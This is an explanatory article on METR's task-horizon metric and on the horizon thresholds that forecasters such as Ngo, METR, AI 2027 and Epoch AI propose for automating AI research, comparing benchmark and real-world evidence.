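# What task horizon would correspond to automating AI research?

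## What a task horizon measures and what counts as automating AI research

A task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters extrapolate its growth to estimate when AI will be able to do AI research by itself, which requires deciding what horizon would be enough. Their answers range from about one work week to ten years or more of human work.

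METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure in its present form. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a scale that would outlast any one benchmark, since models now reach the top of most tests within a few years and you can infer little from a score on one test about a score on another. They used human working time as the scale, which let them compare GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of two seconds, with o3, a 2025 model with a horizon of 110 minutes. They credit the basic idea to the researcher Richard Ngo.

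### How METR computes a horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors. The collection originally had 170 tasks, and METR later expanded it to 228.

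METR then assigns each task a human completion time. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals, called baseliners, to work as fast as they can from the same instructions the AI will get. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If three baseliners finish a task in 4, 6 and 9 hours, the task counts as 6 hours long, because 4 × 6 × 9 is 216 and the cube root of 216 is 6.

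The original study set aside failed human attempts, although only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to include the failures, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

An AI agent, meaning a model plus the software that gives it tools and keeps it going from step to step, then attempts each task. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task; METR now uses six runs. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.

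The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve to the data gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

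An invented agent with a 50% horizon (h) of 10 hours and β = 0.6 illustrates the calculation, using logarithms to base 2. For the 6-hour task above, log₂(10/6) is about 0.74. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.44, and σ(0.44) is about 61%, so an agent that passed four of its six runs on this task would be close to the curve. For a 40-hour task, the same calculation gives 23%. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, which requires h to be about five times t, so this agent's 80% horizon is about two hours. This ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

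An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, though its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its average success rate therefore reflects which tasks it can do at all.

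The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. Doublings are therefore not all equally difficult, and going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. These data can't establish how difficulty rises at hundreds of hours, where many of the proposed thresholds lie, because only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more.

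### What the hours refer to

A task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long those tasks take a human. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for eight hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR measures task horizons on self-contained tasks that have clear written instructions and are scored by a program. It compares the humans in its measurements to new hires or freelance contractors, who are good at the job but know nothing about the project. An experienced insider would often be faster. Each task must be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

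Measurements are less reliable for the longest horizons. METR had real human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. It measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is wide because the model passed so many of the tasks that few remained to establish its upper limit. According to ErnestScribbler, every horizon would also shift by a factor of 2.3 if the baseliners were systematically fast or slow by as much as individual people differ from one another.

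METR's latest update, from November 2026, gives a task horizon of about one work week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. This is presumably the horizon at a 50% success rate, which METR uses for its headline figures. In May 2026, METR was still warning that its suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The November suite reaches further because METR added much longer tasks. It also added open-ended tasks, on which the models did less well, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which also reports the longer tasks.

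### Hours, weeks, months and years

Forecasters give task horizons in hours or in longer units such as months, and they always mean working time. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 hours, while others round it to 160.

| Length of task | Human working hours | Doublings above one work week |
|---|---|---|
| Work week | 40 | 0 |
| Work month | 160 to 167 | about 2 |
| Half a work year | 1,000 | about 4.6 |
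| Work year | 2,000 | about 5.6 |
| Ten work years | 20,000 | about 9 |

A work month of 167 hours is easy to mistake for a calendar week, which has 168 hours. Someone who makes this mistake underestimates the length of the task by a factor of four.

The doublings column is the useful one for forecasting because horizons have so far doubled at a fairly steady pace. A threshold of ten years is about nine doublings above a threshold of one week. Nine doublings would take a little under three years at the pace Faisal reports for recent models (one every 3.6 months), and more than five years at the pace Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025 (one every seven months). The choice of threshold can therefore move a forecast by years, even among people who agree about the trend.

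### The stages of a research project

METR's tasks resemble some parts of AI research more than others. Suppose a team wonders whether a model would learn mathematics better if its training examples came in order of difficulty. Someone has to decide that this question deserves two weeks and a share of the company's chips ahead of twenty other ideas. The team then designs the experiment, choosing how large a model to test on, what to compare it with, and how much improvement would count. Someone writes the code that sorts the examples and connects it to the training system. Once the training runs start, people watch them and restart any that crash.

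The team then has to interpret the results. A small gain might be noise, or the sorting might have accidentally let in extra mathematics. Finally, the team decides what to do next, such as running a bigger test, changing the design or studying a different question.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sets out these stages more formally. The research group listed over sixty tasks done at leading AI companies and sorted them under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. It rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the group's own judgments, which it calls subjective. It criticizes task horizons because the benchmarks behind them miss much of the work on the list. For example, a benchmark task might be to fine-tune a small model, but the job is closer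 to keeping five projects going at once in a million lines of code, with no clear test of success.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used the same six headings to sort the work that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. In January 2026, most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. This probably understates planning, because a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence, while the project's code fills many files. But OpenAI reports that people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

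### What "automation" can mean

Forecasts about automating AI research have several different end points in view, and some of them leave most of those stages to people.

Research acceleration is the least demanding. It is how many times faster AI progresses with AI assistance than it would without, and it can rise well above one while people still choose every project. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes Anthropic's safety policy as defining "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's own research work, and not just extra chips, must also be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met this definition. The evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026),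 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main result as roughly a doubling, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, defines an automated coder as an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI project and so replace its entire coding staff. Of the stages above, an automated coder covers building and much of running, but it need not be any good at choosing what to build.

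An earlier forecast by some of the same people used a harder version, the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* requires the AI to do a company's coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer, in any researcher's area of expertise. The speedup is in how quickly tasks get finished, regardless of how fast the AI "thinks". The definition includes implementing experiments but not coming up with them or ranking them. The forecasters expected the first such system to also have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they did not make that a condition.

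Unlike the coding milestones, full automation of AI research requires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and interpreting their results. The AI Futures Project calls a system capable of full automation a superhuman AI researcher. Its taste matches that of the top human researcher, and it can do all of AI research and development, so human researchers add nothing. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a similar milestone, 99% automation, and does not treat taste and engineering as separate skills. The remaining 1% could be unimportant, but if it included a decision that every project had to wait for, people would still limit the speed of research.

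Companies' own goals fit none of these exactly. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that works under people's direction and can finish clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Naming the target, the tasks and the success rate

Whether a horizon of one work month is enough depends on what is being predicted. If METR is right about Anthropic, a month already looks too high as a threshold for noticeable acceleration, because public models had horizons of about a week when METR reported the speed-up. A month remains a serious proposal as the threshold for an automated coder. Using it as the threshold for full research automation also assumes that an AI able to finish a month of specified work can judge which work is worth doing.

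The kind of task can change the figure just as much. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The 50% horizon on that work would be around two or three hours, compared with a week on METR's suite. Results also varied widely within OpenAI, where the agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that serve its models.

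Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap directly and estimated that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those on Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR side from the models' scores on a general capability index, and because researchers may give their agents some requests that nobody could fulfil, which would lower the internal figures. But the gap would still be large if the ratios were several times too high, so a forecaster who sets a threshold in METR's hours needs a much bigger number than one who sets it for a company's daily work.

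The horizon also depends on the success rate required. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of one work week has an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours. By the same ratio, a forecaster who requires an 80% horizon of one work month is waiting for a 50% horizon of four to six work months, which is two or more extra doublings.

"Success" also needs a definition. OpenAI's intern milestone specifies the length and kind of task, but no success rate. In the six months before OpenAI announced the milestone, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

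## Arguments for a threshold between one week and one month

At the recent pace of growth in task horizons, raising the threshold from one work week to one work month delays the forecast date by only about seven months. People who propose thresholds in this range disagree more about what an AI with such a horizon could do.

### Ngo's t-AGI scale

The one-month figure comes from Richard Ngo's attempt to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo thought it was becoming less useful to ask whether a system is AGI, and suggested a scale instead. On this scale, a system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. The time limit applies only to the experts, so the AI can run for as long as it needs.

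| Time the experts have | Examples of what the AI would do better |
|---|---|
| One hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, most tasks in office jobs |
| One day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps, running scientific experiments |
| One month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, writing a new operating system, making scientific discoveries |
| One year | Nearly everything |

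The scale ends at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts.

Ngo expected long tasks to be harder for AI for several reasons. Even humans struggle to stay coherent over long periods. The longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time, so developers can collect less data.

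The point about computing power draws on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. The estimate used a quantity called "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long a model has to act in training before its developers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Despite the similar name, it is a property of the training process and can't be compared with a task horizon.

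Ngo's scale works as a threshold only if tasks of the same length are about equally hard for AI. A commenter on Ngo's post doubted that they are. The commenter had once spent a month or two working out how to think about a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and had developed a set of interconnected concepts that weren't on the internet. Summarizing a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month. The commenter expected AI to be able to summarize the book soon, but thought language models couldn't do the lidar research without a breakthrough in algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be smaller than people would otherwise think.

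Later measurements support the commenter's general point that length alone doesn't determine difficulty. METR (2026) published a note in January in which one of the horizon paper's main authors discussed the measure's limits. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter. The note also mentions that in OpenAI's benchmark of freelance coding jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed, which is puzzling because price should be a decent guide to how many hours a job takes.

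None of this evidence directly compares a month of coding with a month of forming new ideas, which is the comparison that matters for AI research. The closest evidence is that models did worse on the open-ended tasks METR added in November 2026.

### METR's two reasons for choosing one month

Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon to forecast when AI might be able to produce great economic value, or do catastrophic harm, without human help. They chose a month partly because of Ngo's list of what a one-month AGI could do, and partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding and become productive after about a month.

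Neither reason is specific to AI research. In an appendix to the same paper, Kwa and colleagues say that substantial automation of AI research is likely once horizons reach tens of hours, and that this automation would make a one-month horizon arrive sooner. Anyone who cites METR for a one-month threshold for automating AI research is therefore using a number that METR chose for a different question.

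Ngo's list is also a weaker guide to a one-month task horizon than it looks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, not a one-month AGI. They still think such a system might be capable in many other areas, because progress in different areas has tended to be correlated. But founding a startup and supervising a project consist largely of dealing with people, which none of the tasks in the original suite involved.

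A 50% horizon of one month and a one-month AGI also have different standards of success. Given a hundred projects that would each take a skilled person a month, an AI with a 50% horizon of one month would produce acceptable work on about fifty. A one-month AGI would have to do better than most experts on more than half. Beating an expert is usually harder than producing acceptable work, although the difference shrinks if many of the experts would fail.

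Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of only about an hour and a half for their own baseliners, who could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. They consider this artificially low because their pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly and give up early. Nobody has comparable figures for month-long research projects, so it is hard to say how demanding the standard "better than most experts" would be.

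The examples are also a problem. Few experts could write a serious operating system or get far with a startup in a month, so an AI could beat them over that period and still be a long way from finishing either project.

### The onboarding argument

METR's second reason is more relevant to AI research, where much of the work depends on knowing the context of a particular project. Kwa and colleagues suggest that an AI with a one-month horizon could learn this context as a new employee does, and could then do both high-context tasks and low-context tasks like those in METR's suite.

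METR found some evidence of how much context matters. It compared how long maintainers of one of its own code repositories and outside contractors took to fix five real issues from that repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. The maintainers took less than five minutes on their easiest issue, which was to write simple comments in ten files. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed at it in all of their roughly thirty attempts. These models date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current models, but the gap between the maintainers' and contractors' times doesn't depend on the models.

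Even if context is this important, it's not clear why the threshold should be a month. According to the article Kwa and colleagues cite, onboarding can last from a few weeks to more than a year, and they add that employees often become useful midway through. The same argument could therefore support a threshold of two weeks or several months, depending on the job.

A task horizon also doesn't measure learning on the job. METR's tasks are self-contained, so an AI could reach a one-month horizon without having to find out how a team works or why it abandoned an earlier approach. An AI that could build a large program from a written specification might still do badly at work that depends on learning these things.

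On the other hand, AI may need much less time than a person to learn the context. A new engineer might spend weeks reading code, old discussions and records of failed experiments. An AI could read them in minutes if the company gave it access, and might then do high-context work with a horizon well short of a month. The time saved depends on how much of the knowledge is written down. The lidar designer's understanding came from weeks of working on the problem, and there was no document a newcomer could have read instead.

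*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues more simply that most jobs require little planning or execution beyond one month, so an AI that could do anything a remote worker can do in a month would be ready to automate much of the economy. The post adds that METR's study doesn't predict this, because the study covers only technical and reasoning tasks. The premise may also fit AI research less well than most jobs, since it can take many months to find out whether a research direction was good.

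METR's January 2026 note reaffirmed the extrapolation to one month and counted it among the paper's most important results. But the note called it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of a horizon of months or years. Most human projects of that length involve working with others. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. According to METR, neither interpretation is the right one, because none of its tasks at the time included back-and-forth with a person.

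### Could one month remove the limit altogether?

Nikola Jurkovic made a bolder claim for one month in *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Jurkovic reasoned that causing a catastrophe would take at least a year of skilled human work, so an AI would need a horizon of at least one work year.

A commenter replied that what matters is a project's "irreducible time horizon", meaning the longest or hardest stretch of work it can't do without, rather than its total length. AI can already do some things that would take a person more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction. The commenter wasn't convinced that any task has an irreducible horizon of a year, and found it plausible that the first AIs with "reliable 1-month time horizons" would be no more limited by the length of tasks than humans are. They called it unlikely but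 possible that the same would be true at one week.

Someone then asked whether "time horizon" meant METR's measure or the "True Time Horizon", and the commenter had something closer to the second in mind. Neither defined "True Time Horizon", which presumably means the horizon on real work in general. The commenter added that the claim was also fairly plausible for well-scoped AI research tasks that a person could do remotely from start to finish.

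"Reliable" isn't defined as a specific success rate either, and the choice of rate makes a large difference. If it means 80% on month-long tasks, the corresponding 50% horizon is four to six work months. If it means 95%, the invented agent from the previous section, whose 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, would need a 50% horizon about 30 times as long as the task, which is some 5,000 hours, or two and a half work years. This is only an illustration, because METR's data can't establish horizons at such high success rates. But a one-month threshold at high reliability could be equivalent to a threshold of years in METR's headline figures, which are 50% horizons.

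The claim also covers only the ability to stick with a long project. An AI could match a person at that and still be worse at programming or at choosing experiments. The commenter made a similar distinction for large coordinated cyberattacks, where the main obstacles included programming skill and getting enough computing power, as well as carrying out a plan coherently. The commenter would not have been surprised if a model that could manage such an attack were still unreliable at one-day AI research tasks.

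### Kokotajlo's 2,000 seconds

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, proposed a far shorter threshold in the 2023 comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Kokotajlo expected AIs that could do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks of 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) to be automating huge portions of AI research. Faster research would then make 10,000-second tasks feasible in less than a year, and progress would keep accelerating. Kokotajlo also thought an AI that was very good at all 2,000-second tasks would need only a little more training to do much longer ones. Kokotajlo's median forecast for reaching 2,000 seconds was 2026.

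By METR's measure, models passed this length much earlier. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes, but there was no sign of research automation on the scale Kokotajlo described. In early 2025, METR found little or no productivity gain from AI among experienced open-source developers, including on short tasks.

But this was an imperfect test of the claim, because Kokotajlo was talking about nearly all intellectual tasks of a given length, while METR's figure is for success on half of a set of software tasks. The 80% horizon is a little closer to what Kokotajlo meant, and in November 2025 it was still only about 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

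Late 2026 is a better time to check Kokotajlo's claim, since 2026 is the year he named. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its success falls off with task length as the invented agent's does, the formula from the previous section gives it a success rate of about 98% on 33-minute tasks. That would meet Kokotajlo's condition on tasks like METR's. METR's estimate that AI roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic also makes his claim look much more plausible than it did in 2025. Still, a doubling is well short of the runaway acceleration he expected to follow within a year. It is also unclear whether models can do nearly all half-hour tasks outside METR's suite, such as judging whether an odd result is worth pursuing.

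### Proposals of 20 and 40 hours

One danger METR discussed in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR extrapolated past growth aggressively to get a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026. It considered even 20 hours too short to pose this danger.

The reason was the time people spend checking code. METR thought that, in at least some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth as long as writing it by hand. Suppose an engineer needs six minutes to review code that would have taken an hour to write. Even if the AI writes it instantly, the engineer can't work more than ten times as fast. A larger speed-up requires AI that can do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight, and METR didn't expect models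 with horizons under 20 hours to be reliable enough for that.

So METR considered 20 hours safe, and the report doesn't name a level that would be enough for a tenfold speed-up. METR's November 2026 figure is about one work week, twice that level. If AI has only about doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, a one-week horizon on METR's scale has not been enough for a tenfold speed-up. Companies may need more time to learn to use these models, so models with a one-week horizon could eventually speed up research more than they have so far.

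*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. One researcher at a leading AI company called a 40-hour horizon an important benchmark, apparently one that METR had listed, and guessed that it was "another five doublings" away. The researcher assumed four months per doubling, which put the 40-hour horizon in spring 2027. METR's reading of about a week had come several months before the interviews.

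Participants in four of the interviews described a similar progression, from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more that AI would do on its own. The published excerpts don't include an argument for why 40 hours should matter more than 20 or 80. A 40-hour week is a natural unit, though, because someone with a week's assignment can often work unsupervised until the next meeting.

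According to Field and colleagues, the researcher who named 40 hours also thought that a model must be able to evaluate its own answers before it can improve itself, and that human time would then stop being a major constraint on progress. A model could complete 40-hour tasks that are scored automatically and still lack this ability. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. For most of this group, a 40-hour horizon would therefore be a sign of progress toward automated research, but it would leave open whether AI could come up with the ideas.

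### Epoch AI's "ten-minute AGI" objection

In 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked in a post what had become of "ten-minute AGI". People were still writing their own emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write and an AI that could do most one-hour tasks should have taken over that work. Epoch AI accepts that some people may have been underusing AI, but gives three deeper reasons, which apply to thresholds of any length.

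Horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. If METR had used chess, it would have measured horizons of hours or days for computers in the early 1990s. On a benchmark of simple computer tasks, which took people a median of under two minutes, the best AI systems then available succeeded on a little over 40% of tasks, compared with about 73% for humans. This is a strong objection to using METR's horizons to predict the automation of all office work, but a weaker one for AI research, because METR's suite consists largely of software and machine learning tasks.

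Another reason is reliability. Epoch AI extrapolated the drop in horizon between 50% and 80% success to higher success rates, and estimated that an AI with a one-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99%. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows the right success rate for most work, and that people fail too. Failure may be more acceptable in research than in self-driving cars, since a team can discard a bad experiment if someone notices the problem.

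The remaining reason is that real tasks depend on information from other tasks. To answer an email about a job, an AI has to know whether you are interested and when you are free. To follow up on a conversation, it has to know what you talked about. Companies could give AI more of this information, but that might mean recording people's conversations, which would create privacy and security problems.

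AI companies are in a better position than most to give their agents what their researchers know, because much of it is already in code, chat messages and experiment logs, and they have a strong incentive to make it available. But the horizon of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks was only about a sixteenth of what models reached on METR's suite. If that ratio held for longer tasks, an AI that could succeed half the time on OpenAI research tasks that take a person a 40-hour week would have a horizon of about 640 hours on METR's suite, or nearly four work months.

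## Why some forecasts require months or years of benchmark horizon

An hour of real work can be harder for an AI than an hour of work in METR's task suite, and forecasters who allow for this have proposed the longest thresholds. The best-documented example is AI 2027's timelines forecast from April 2025, in which Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each estimated the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central estimate was ten work years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

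### The two estimates in AI 2027

Each forecaster gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. All the figures are for tasks the AI completes 80% of the time.

| Estimate | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, real work | 1 week | 6 months | 12 years |
| Lifland, extension of METR's suite | 1 month | 10 years | 1,200 years |
| Jurkovic, METR's suite | 16 hours | 1.5 months | 2 years (4,000 hours) |

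The ranges are lognormal, meaning they form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the median of each is the geometric mean of its two ends (the square root of their product). Lifland's estimate for real work runs from 40 to 24,000 hours, so its median is about 980 hours, or six work months. The benchmark estimate runs from one month to 1,200 years, with a median of 10 years. Jurkovic's range of 16 to 4,000 hours has a median of about 253 hours, or a month and a half of work.

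The median therefore depends heavily on the top of the range, where there is the least evidence. If Lifland had set the top of the benchmark range at 4,800 years instead of 1,200 and kept the bottom the same, the median would have doubled to 20 years.

Lifland reasoned that an AI that could consistently do six-month real-world tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a horizon under a week was very unlikely to be enough.

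The 80% success rate was a compromise. METR takes its task lengths only from people who succeeded, and the forecast requires the AI to be at least as fast as they were. Equally skilled people would often fail or take longer, so an AI with skills as well-rounded as those of a company's engineers could match them with a success rate slightly below 50%. But the AI systems of 2025 had much more uneven skills than people, and Lifland thought they might need a success rate above 90% to match the engineers. He expected a superhuman coder to be somewhere in between, and METR already published 80% horizons.

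### Converting real hours into benchmark hours

Lifland's two medians differ by a factor of 20 because he allows for the difference between METR's tasks and coding work at an AI company.

Part of the difference is in the tasks. Lifland guessed that the most important problem was poor feedback, since engineers often have no test for whether they have done the right thing. Longer tasks added to METR's suite wouldn't necessarily have this problem, so an AI might complete six-month benchmark tasks and still fail at real six-month projects.

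The other part comes from how long people take. Lifland defined the length of a real task as the time it takes the best people with strong incentives. METR's baseliners are competent, but they aren't the best in the world, aren't always experts in the task, and don't know the code. They take longer, so the same task counts as more hours. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers showed how large this effect can be, but Lifland expected it to matter less on long tasks, which give a newcomer time to learn the code.

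However, some of METR's scoring programs are unrealistically strict, so the benchmark may be harder than real work in some respects.

Lifland was very unsure about the factor of 20, which the forecast doesn't calculate from these considerations. The top of his range is 600 times the bottom for real work and 14,400 times the bottom for benchmarks. If his uncertainty about the conversion was independent of his uncertainty about real work, the extra width implies an 80% range of roughly 0.6 to 700 for the conversion factor.

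Evidence from 2026 gives ratios surprisingly similar to Lifland's, which was largely a judgment call. The results of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks implied a ratio of about 16, and Naam estimated 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. But the ratio of 16 comes from tasks of a few hours, and nobody has measured the ratio for projects of several months. It could be smaller for those projects, because newcomers would have time to catch up, or larger, because mistakes could go unnoticed for longer.

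For some work, the ratio goes the other way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimated that 50% horizons were around 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of only about 4. If a model can have a horizon 20 times longer than METR's figure on one kind of coding and 16 times shorter on another, no single conversion factor applies to all coding. A milestone that requires AI to do all the coding depends on the least favorable ratio.

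### Jurkovic's argument from the baseliners

Jurkovic estimated the benchmark threshold directly, starting from the fact that METR's human baseliners had a horizon of only about 90 minutes. If professional programmers score 90 minutes, an AI with the same score might already outperform people at many coding tasks. Jurkovic considered ten years a sensible upper bound on the task length an AI would need to reach. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon would probably be able to automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues.

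A threshold near 90 minutes now looks much too low. OpenAI's o3 passed that level in 2025, and AI companies still employ programmers even though the best models now have horizons of about a week. METR also considers the baseliners' score artificially low. But Jurkovic's argument still shows that a horizon isn't a limit on how long someone can usefully work, because programmers who would score 90 minutes on METR's suite finish projects that take months.

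Jurkovic was also describing an AI that automates large parts of the work with some help. That is an easier goal than a superhuman coder, which must handle every coding task, because people can still do the hardest ones. Lifland could have agreed that a one-month horizon was enough for Jurkovic's goal and still have thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of years.

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but both forecasters got a median of 2027 for the superhuman coder when they extrapolated the growth in horizons. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's threshold was about 16 doublings higher, and reaching it would have taken six years at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. In the simulations, however, AI sped up its own development. In 45% of Lifland's simulations, each doubling also took 10% less time than the one before.

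The model's forecast depended heavily on how it handled growth. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing problems identified by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, moved the median date, using Lifland's estimates, from August 2027 to November 2029.

### Counting the other obstacles separately

The forecast's second method requires a much shorter horizon and adds time for the other obstacles. It starts with an AI that matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which people typically spend eight hours. Lifland thought such an AI would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours.

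The AI then has to reach a horizon of about one month on projects with clear instructions and automatic tests. Lifland chose a month because it seemed about right for the easier end of difficult coding projects. The simulation used a range of 8 to 1,000 hours, with a median of 89 hours (just over two weeks). He expected that overcoming the remaining obstacles would bring the horizon to about six months.

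Each later milestone keeps the earlier requirements and adds one more. The forecasters estimated how many months of AI progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to get from each milestone to the next. The FutureSearch column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters from that company. The figures are medians, with 80% ranges in parentheses.

| Gap | What the AI has to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
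|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Codebase size | Changes to files totaling over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Missing feedback | No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
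| Specialization | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Obstacles that nobody has thought of | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Reaching the required horizon takes up about half of Jurkovic's total forecast time but only a sixth of FutureSearch's. Compared with Lifland and Jurkovic, FutureSearch expected AI to reach that horizon sooner but to take longer to close every other gap.

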